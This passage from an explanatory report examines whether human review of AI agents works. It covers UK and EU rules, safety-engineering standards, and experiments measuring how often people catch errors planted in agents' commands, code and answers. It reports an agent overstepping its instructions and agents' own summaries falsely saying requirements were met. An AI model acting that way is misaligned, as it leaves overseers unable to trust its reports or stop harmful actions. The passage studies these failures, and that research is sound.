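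The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its guidance on automated decision-making, sets out what human review requires. The reviewer must consider the decision while it can still be changed, have the ability and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the facts behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because every decision about a person must be reviewed this way. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

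*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, gives an example in which software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read everyone's answers but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. A single review step can therefore be real for some cases and symbolic for others. A developer may likewise read every deletion command closely but approve every change to a settings file without looking.

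The UK rules mainly require evidence that someone reviewed a decision and could have changed it, not that the review made decisions better. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement alone would be a poor test, because a very good reviewer may also reject few actions, as reviewer B did in the earlier example.

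The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closest among these bodies to asking for results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is not a formality. Oversight is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, such as by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions overlap, since both involve improvement, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes how the person takes part and "effective" describes the result. On that reading, a developer who studies the deletion command for ten minutes and then approves it has taken part meaningfully, but the oversight was not effective.

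The EDPS also recommends that, as a cautious default, organisations treat a system as though it were deciding alone if people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

### What safety engineers require

Chemical plants and refineries use a stricter test. Under IEC 61511, an international standard for their safety systems, engineers may count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it has four properties. It must be specific, or designed to prevent a particular dangerous event. It must be independent of whatever caused the event and of the other layers. It must be dependable, with a known and low probability of failing when needed. It must also be auditable, so that people can test it regularly.

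By convention, engineers usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail about one time in ten. They assume even this much reliability only if the alarm is clear, the operator is trained to respond, and there is enough time to do so. They also avoid counting the same operator as two layers of protection, because one distracted person could miss both alarms.

Suppose the shop expects its agent to attempt two disastrous deletions a year and will accept one every fifty years. It needs to reduce the risk a hundredfold. By the engineers' convention, a developer's review of the commands counts as a tenfold reduction at most, so the remaining tenfold reduction has to come from something that doesn't depend on the developer.

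A factor of ten is probably generous for an approval prompt. An alarm sounds when a measurement leaves its normal range, but an approval prompt may appear for every harmless command, so it is not specific. If the prompt shows only the agent's own description of the command, it is not independent either, because the agent that mistook customers for test accounts also wrote the description. An approval log records that someone clicked, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake.

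The shop's block on commands that match more than 500 accounts is a much better safeguard. It guards against one kind of event, a very large deletion, and gets its count from the database. Anyone can test it by trying to delete 600 fake accounts.

| Criterion | Arrangements it requires | Evidence of results it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Four conditions of Sterz and colleagues | Power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions | None specified |
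| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | None specified, although reducing risk is the stated aim |
| GDPR and UK rules | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision | None about accuracy; the UK draft asks for a record of the person's part |
| "Effective" oversight as the EDPS defines it | Careful design of the reviewer's role | A good effect on outcomes, but with no set test and no legal force |
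| Independent protection layer | Separation from the cause and from other layers | A known probability of failure and regular tests |

### Oversight and control

An organisation can promise human oversight without having anything that could stop a mistake in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control aims to prevent failures, either through limits people set before the system runs or through decisions someone makes while it is running. Oversight sets policy or examines what has already happened, mostly to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid them. The shop's 500-account block and approval prompt are control, while a monthly review of everything the agent has deleted is oversight.

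Oversight can prevent harm only if it comes with some means of control. A warning about a strange deletion is useless if nobody can stop the deletion. But the boundary between oversight and control is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system as it runs. They concede that a quality inspector on a production line can count as either oversight or control, depending on whether managers treat the line and the inspector as one system.

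A person cannot control a system in real time if it acts faster than they can react, as a car's fuel injection does, or if they don't understand what its actions will lead to. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the developers often fail to foresee. People can test such changes, but on this view watching them happen is not meaningful oversight. This view is too sweeping for agents in general, since a person can object to deleting 9,200 accounts without foreseeing every consequence. It is more convincing for a change that looks harmless but breaks something in a distant part of the program.

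Limits set in advance can replace a person only where someone can specify what the system must not do in every relevant situation. This is normally possible for a fuel pump, but nobody can list every harmful command for an agent with a command line and an open-ended task. A second reviewer who checks the records afterwards may find a mistake that the first overlooked, but not a mistake that neither of them understands.

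The remaining options are to give the agent less access or to give people more time. The shop could have the agent mark accounts as deleted and erase them a week later, which would extend the deadline from one minute to seven days. The draft European standard has a separate clause for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

### How review can make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a review step that catches few mistakes can be harmful as well as wasteful. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep discretion over an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but Green argues that the evidence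 mostly contradicts this. People often follow wrong advice and override correct advice.

Green also concludes from this that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems and shift blame. The promise that a person will catch the errors removes an objection that might otherwise have kept a flawed system out of use. When the system does harm, the agency that chose it and the company that built it can blame the official who approved the decision, even if that official had little chance of knowing it was wrong.

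Both effects could arise in the shop. Suppose its managers would normally give the agent only a copy of the customer database, but they grant access to the real one because a developer approves each command. A mistaken deletion in the copy would harm no customers, but if the developer catches 30% of mistaken deletions in the real database, the other 70% go through. Customers would be safer if the agent had no approval prompt and worked only on the copy. The record would also show the developer's name next to any mistaken deletion they approved.

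Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before putting the algorithm into use. The public would have a chance to review both the justification and the evidence. Agencies could no longer approve a system first and find out later whether anyone can supervise it. These requirements would cause delays, and for a small organization, a formal study of its reviewers may be out of proportion to the risk.

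Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism of human oversight but argue against abandoning it. They cite cases in which people identified automated systems' errors, and they argue that research is revealing what helps people do so. Both sides agree that adding a person is not enough, and whether a particular reviewer can do the job has to be tested.

### What review is for besides accuracy

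Another reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. The GDPR's rights to be heard and to contest a decision give the affected person a part in the process. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which the person can request after a solely automated one. Intervention can bring out facts missing from the system's data, such as an illness that explains a missed payment. It may be valuable even if the decision stands, because the person has received reasons and had a chance to answer them.

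The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people who judge others should themselves be open to being judged in the same way. A machine cannot stand trial or lose its home. On this view, a human judge has value even if a machine would reach more accurate verdicts, because judgment by an equal is part of what citizens owe one another.

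Accountability is a third purpose. Manheim and Homewood note that the law sometimes requires someone to answer for a decision, not just take part in it. But naming someone does not give them influence. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight and moral responsibility, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and they saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

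These arguments are strong for decisions about benefits, jobs or prison. They are much weaker for most of what agents do, such as changing a settings file, where nobody's dignity depends on a person's approval. They also don't justify a symbolic step, because an appeal gives people very little if the reviewer cannot change the decision. They do change what to measure in an appeal process. The relevant figure is how often a justified objection changes the decision, and a low catch rate across all decisions would not show that the process had failed.

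### A test for any review step

Someone who wants to know whether a particular review step is symbolic can ask six questions.

1. Would any outcome differ if the step disappeared and everything else stayed the same? Look for actions that a reviewer stopped or changed, and check whether the reviewer was right. Finding none does not prove that the step is symbolic, because the agent may have made no mistakes in that period, or its users may have worked more carefully because they expected a check.

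2. What does the organisation allow only because the step exists? If the agent would lose access to the real database without an approval prompt, the prompt has to be good enough to justify that access.

3. Does a refusal hold, and does it come in time? Refuse a harmless command, then look in the database to see whether the agent made the change anyway. Compare the time a reviewer needs with the time the damage takes.

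4. What does the reviewer know that did not come from the agent? A count taken directly from the database is worth more than the agent's summary of its own command.

5. What does refusing cost the reviewer? If approving takes one click and refusing means a written explanation and a late release, many doubtful actions will get through.

6. When did someone last test the step with known errors, and how many did the reviewers catch? The test should cover the type of action in question, since a developer who reads deletion commands carefully may hardly look at anything else.

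## Experiments that plant errors in an agent's work

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors in an agent's work and recording what share of them people stop. In such experiments from 2026, catch rates ranged from 14% to 60%. That range is so wide that an average would mean little, and most of what can be learned comes from how the experiments differed.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

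The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to show most users an approval prompt before it ran a command. In auto mode, a language model instead checks proposed actions and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. Anthropic concluded that this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and in August 2026 it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans.

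Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

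The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that a person and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been useful.

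Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If the late commands went mainly to people who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

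With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. They may have understood that a command would erase files and approved it anyway, because the test environment was disposable and refusing would only delay the work. The vendor's record of approvals doesn't separate testers who missed the danger from those who saw it and didn't care. A developer guarding a real customer database would probably refuse more often.

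Anthropic answers this objection with data from real use, where real work was at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

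Each tester saw only one planted command, which kept them from growing suspicious. One command per tester is enough to estimate the average refusal rate, but not to tell whether a seventh of the testers would refuse nearly every dangerous command or all of them would refuse about one in seven. The difference matters to a company choosing reviewers, because in the first case it could pick the careful ones.

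A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this comparison. If the testers also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their sensitivity was zero. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do in ordinary work, their d′ was about 0.8, close to that of the weak reviewer A in the earlier example. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap for auto mode by reporting that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. The check's advantage is therefore very unlikely to come only from a stricter threshold, although the 0.4% was measured on an earlier version and different actions.

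Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and it hasn't published the planted commands or explained who chose them. If they came from the categories the check looks for, the check had an advantage it would lack against less obvious mistakes. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, not Anthropic, which is some protection. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, also tested the check independently, on tasks that left unclear what the user had authorised. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely believable that the check beats constant approval by people, but points out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

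These objections weaken the 13.6% figure more than the comparison with auto mode. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' catch rate, it would be 41%, less than half of auto mode's. But the comparison applies to people who approve commands while busy with something else. Anthropic did not test a group told to examine each command carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the earlier article, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

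### Code that passes its tests

A person facing an approval prompt usually judges one command in a few seconds. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead gave people a complete piece of work and as long as they wanted to examine it. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they noticed they had stopped checking only when something went visibly wrong. One recalled that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

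The experiment had 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers. In each of six short tasks, they asked a coding agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could submit the function only after it passed automatic tests that they could not see. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

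The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the tests. For instance, one task was to write a function that added up each member's charges and subtracted refunds, and the defective version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but the supplied example did not reveal the defect.

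Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked, which the researchers measured by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see people do, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. Surveys of reviewers measure perceived oversight and activity logs measure behavioural oversight, but neither measures effective oversight.

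Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (The software recorded no outcome for the 72nd.) Their confidence barely predicted which defects they resolved. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, but average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 in the first three to 4.09 in the last three.

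Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they looked for it. They also spent 62% of their time not typing on the tasks where they resolved the defect, against 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing is therefore a misleading sign of diligence. Participants also wore smart glasses and a watch that recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these measurements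 reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones.

By going through each participant's messages, tests and edits, the researchers could see where checking had broken down.

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
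| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant found the defect with a well-aimed check and fixed it | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more checking than the rules required, so a log would have recorded a review. Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code finds a defect only by luck unless someone has thought about what might be wrong. Nine defects also got through after the participant had produced evidence of them, so showing people the right information doesn't ensure that they will interpret it correctly.

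Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Practice, or feedback, seems to have helped too, as the share resolved rose from 10 of 36 in the first half to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they recognised the defects more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of this came from learning the interface and how much from growing suspicion. One participant who had failed a task in the first half said it suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that people at work seldom have about a tool that has just succeeded.

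Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This is the most striking result but also the least secure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. A visible failure may make people careful and one success may make them relax again, but chance or the particular people and tasks probably explain part of the drop. The 9% comes from six people. Participants also resolved about 40% of silent defects overall, whether these came before or after the visible failure, so if their caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to somewhere near 40%.

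The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers wrote. Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a task about merging overlapping class times, where the code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. Two more tasks like either of these would have changed the average considerably. Participants also had little at stake, and one admitted to trying less hard because of it. The false-alarm rate is missing here too, because the researchers don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

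### Showing people what the agent did

If people fail mainly because they don't know where to look, a better display might show them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its plan, each action and screenshots of the pages it visits. The researchers ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. They used mistakes the agent had made by itself rather than planted errors, and in the second and third studies they chose finished tasks whose correct answers they knew.

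In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The record of the agent's actions was long and repetitive, and several participants had doubts they never followed up.

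The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a short text with citations, and 65% from a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the display mattered. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent has read the wrong number off a page.

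For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Every participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
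| Average time to judge, for wrong answers that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments, far too few to distinguish from chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, while the number of correct answers they wrongly rejected fell from two with the old interface to none with the new one. The new interface also left participants more confident in the errors they missed.

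People found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with 12 participants the 95% confidence interval for that effect includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Both effects need to be tested in a larger study.

The design of the interface may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand to imitate an automated version, and they based them on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these wrong ticks, which were easy to scan, made people too confident. The interface added no evidence from other sources, so it repeated the mistakes in the agent's account.

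### Experiments in which people did better

People have done considerably better with approval prompts than Anthropic's testers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

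One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a d′ of about 1.8. They made all 18 decisions in less than two and a half minutes. One of the actions counted as going too far, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was debatable, and 30 of the 34 people allowed it. Leaving it out raises the share blocked to 68%.

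In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These people saw little more than half as many prompts, but they blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the first group. This suggests that people miss some bad actions for reasons other than being tired of prompts. However, the session was too short for much fatigue to develop, so cutting prompts might still help over a working day.

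The third group, Yan's main interest, set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. Assignment to groups was only partly random because everyone who joined late went into the third group, but the gap was similar among people who joined earlier. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a survey of users would not have revealed a problem with the rules.

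*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data, instead of planting errors in the agents' work. This method has the advantage that any mistake is the agent's own. People watched one of the agents and could take over from it. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulative designs than unsupervised ones. But supervision was tiring, and people concentrated so narrowly on parts of the agent's work that they still fell for some of the designs.

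Knowledge of the subject doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the system's ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the system's. They did so in 21% of cases where the system was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so counting revisions would have been almost useless for estimating the number of errors.

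### Why the catch rates differ

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common errors were | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands, during other work | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its tests | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks, visible failures in 2 more | 39% of silent defects | Not reported |
| *EduPanel* | An AI system's ratings | About a quarter | 44% | 10% |
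| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished answers from a web agent | Half | 54% with either interface | 8% old, 0% new |
| Yan, people approving every action | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single cause to explain the ranking, but some explanations are more plausible than others. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted them. In Yan's study, deciding what to allow was the whole task, and participants had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be free to do. Yan also described every action in ordinary words, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas only people who can read shell commands understand them. Finally, errors made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, and in the laboratory work on vigilance,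 people reported a larger share of targets when targets were common.

Developers also seem to treat commands and code differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative, and respondents may have overstated their care. Still, a team with a good record of reviewing code may not stop a dangerous command, such as a deletion, which may leave no trace in the code that the team later reviews.

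### How far the results carry over to real work

Planting errors lets researchers calculate what share of them is caught, because they know the total, such as the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. It also allows a fair comparison between reviewers or designs, because they all face the same mistakes. Such comparisons probably carry over to other settings better than the catch rates. The 39% figure in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues would change with a different set of defects, while the finding that confidence doesn't track success held across tasks from easy to very hard.

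Using these catch rates to predict performance in real work is much harder, because experiments can distort the rates in either direction. An experiment may underestimate how well people catch errors because low stakes make them careless, or overestimate it because frequent errors and the feeling of being tested make them suspicious. Anthropic's design avoided most of the suspicion by planting one command among many real ones, but the stakes were very low because the planted command could not run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used genuine mistakes, but half of the answers in their experiment were wrong. Nobody has measured how large these two effects are for people supervising agents, so there is no sound way to correct for them.

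Planted errors may also differ in kind from an agent's natural mistakes. Researchers need to plant errors that are beyond dispute, but natural mistakes are often debatable. One participant supervising Magentic-UI noticed that it had found only five of the six recipes requested and decided that this was "probably good enough". Natural mistakes can also look like sensible steps towards the user's goal, which is often why the agent took them. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the planted commands, but in the company's earlier test it missed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had overstepped its instructions. This fits the expectation that natural mistakes are harder to catch, but the difference may mean little because the set of 52 is small and the check has since changed.

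All of these experiments also ended at the moment of decision, so none measured whether anyone noticed the damage or could undo it after a mistake took effect. They help estimate s, the share of mistakes stopped in advance, in the formula for correction capacity, but not d or r.

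## Trials of human review of algorithmic advice

A reviewer who catches some of a system's mistakes can still make its results worse by also rejecting correct output. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare the results of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together.

Suppose the online shop has to sort 100 suspicious orders into genuine and fraudulent ones. Its staff get 70 right by themselves, a fraud-detection program gets 90 right by itself, and staff who see the program's advice get 84 right. A trial that didn't test the program alone would correctly show that its advice raised staff accuracy by 14 points, which is a good reason to buy the program, but would miss that the staff's review made the results worse. The staff corrected 4 of the program's 10 mistakes and reversed 10 of its 90 correct answers, so the shop would have got 6 more orders right without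 the review, even though a catch rate of 40% is no worse than in several of the experiments with agents.

A trial that didn't test staff working without the program could show that reviewers improve on the program's advice, but not that staff do better with the program than without it.

### Comparisons with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

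*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the meta-analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set, and still found a loss. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). There had been some reason to think the loss might be fading, because the earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out.

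Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other results, more than nine tenths of the total, show whether people do better with AI's help but not whether they improve on the AI's performance alone.

If people are better than the AI, a reviewer may improve on its output and still do worse than they would have done without seeing it. The meta-analysis would count this as a loss against the better of the two, but an organisation that had already decided to use the AI would be right to keep the reviewer. The finding is evidence against review mainly where the AI is better than people. In the 2026 analysis, the AI was typically better at tasks in which people made decisions, while people and AI performed more alike at creating things.

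The averages also combine very different results, including gains in speed, creative quality and accuracy, so they predict little about any particular workplace. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the numbers may well be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because it closely matches the earlier analysis, which the researchers did without this automated process.

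### Checking answers outside one's expertise

A person and an AI together can outperform either one alone even if the person never catches the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model did better on a test of factual knowledge than either people or the model alone. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

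Suppose a person knows 30 of 100 answers for certain, and the model gets 80% right both on those 30 questions and on the other 70. The rule gives 30 correct answers from the person and 56 from the model, or 86 in total. That is better than the 80 the model gets alone, but all 14 of its mistakes on the other 70 questions go uncorrected. If the model also gets every question right that the person knows, the person adds nothing.

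The evidence for the rule is indirect. Participants who answered correctly had asked the model an average of 4.5 questions, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they asked none. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern disappeared in a second task about long stories. Participants had no time to read those stories in full, so they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

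Recchia and colleagues then directly tested how well people check an AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work on 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, participants gave their final probabilities. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

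GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so their research made them no more accurate than accepting every answer would have.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they saw it and again after they researched the question, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers, so the research did provide some information. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would on average become less confident in wrong answers as they learned more. Participants often treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

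For the cases GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the questions on its lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could work carefully through a whole list and become more confident in a mistake. The result may not apply to lawyers or surgeons checking answers in their own fields, since the researchers deliberately chose subjects that most participants didn't know.

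### Overseeing a discriminatory system

Reviewers also have to want to correct a system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discrimination by an AI. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which players could repay or keep borrowed money. They then used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. One version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" version ignored both.

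The researchers then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of them decided alone, a third had the fair AI's recommendations and a third had the discriminatory AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

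Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. German participants tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones.

Two summaries of the project seem to disagree about how much the AI influenced overseers, but both can be true. EU Policy Lab (2024), a group within the Commission, reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. People can follow two systems equally often while rarely following either.

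The experiment gave participants little chance to spot an individual mistake. They saw the same applicant characteristics as the discriminatory AI did, and no single choice between a man and a woman proves discrimination. Comparing the system's recommendations for men and women over many choices is much more likely to reveal it than reviewing one pair at a time. The payment also rewarded participants for choosing whoever seemed likely to perform best. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

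### A randomised trial in a bail court

Studies of court decisions can't rely on questions with known answers, as laboratory experiments can. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate whether they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the score into a recommendation.

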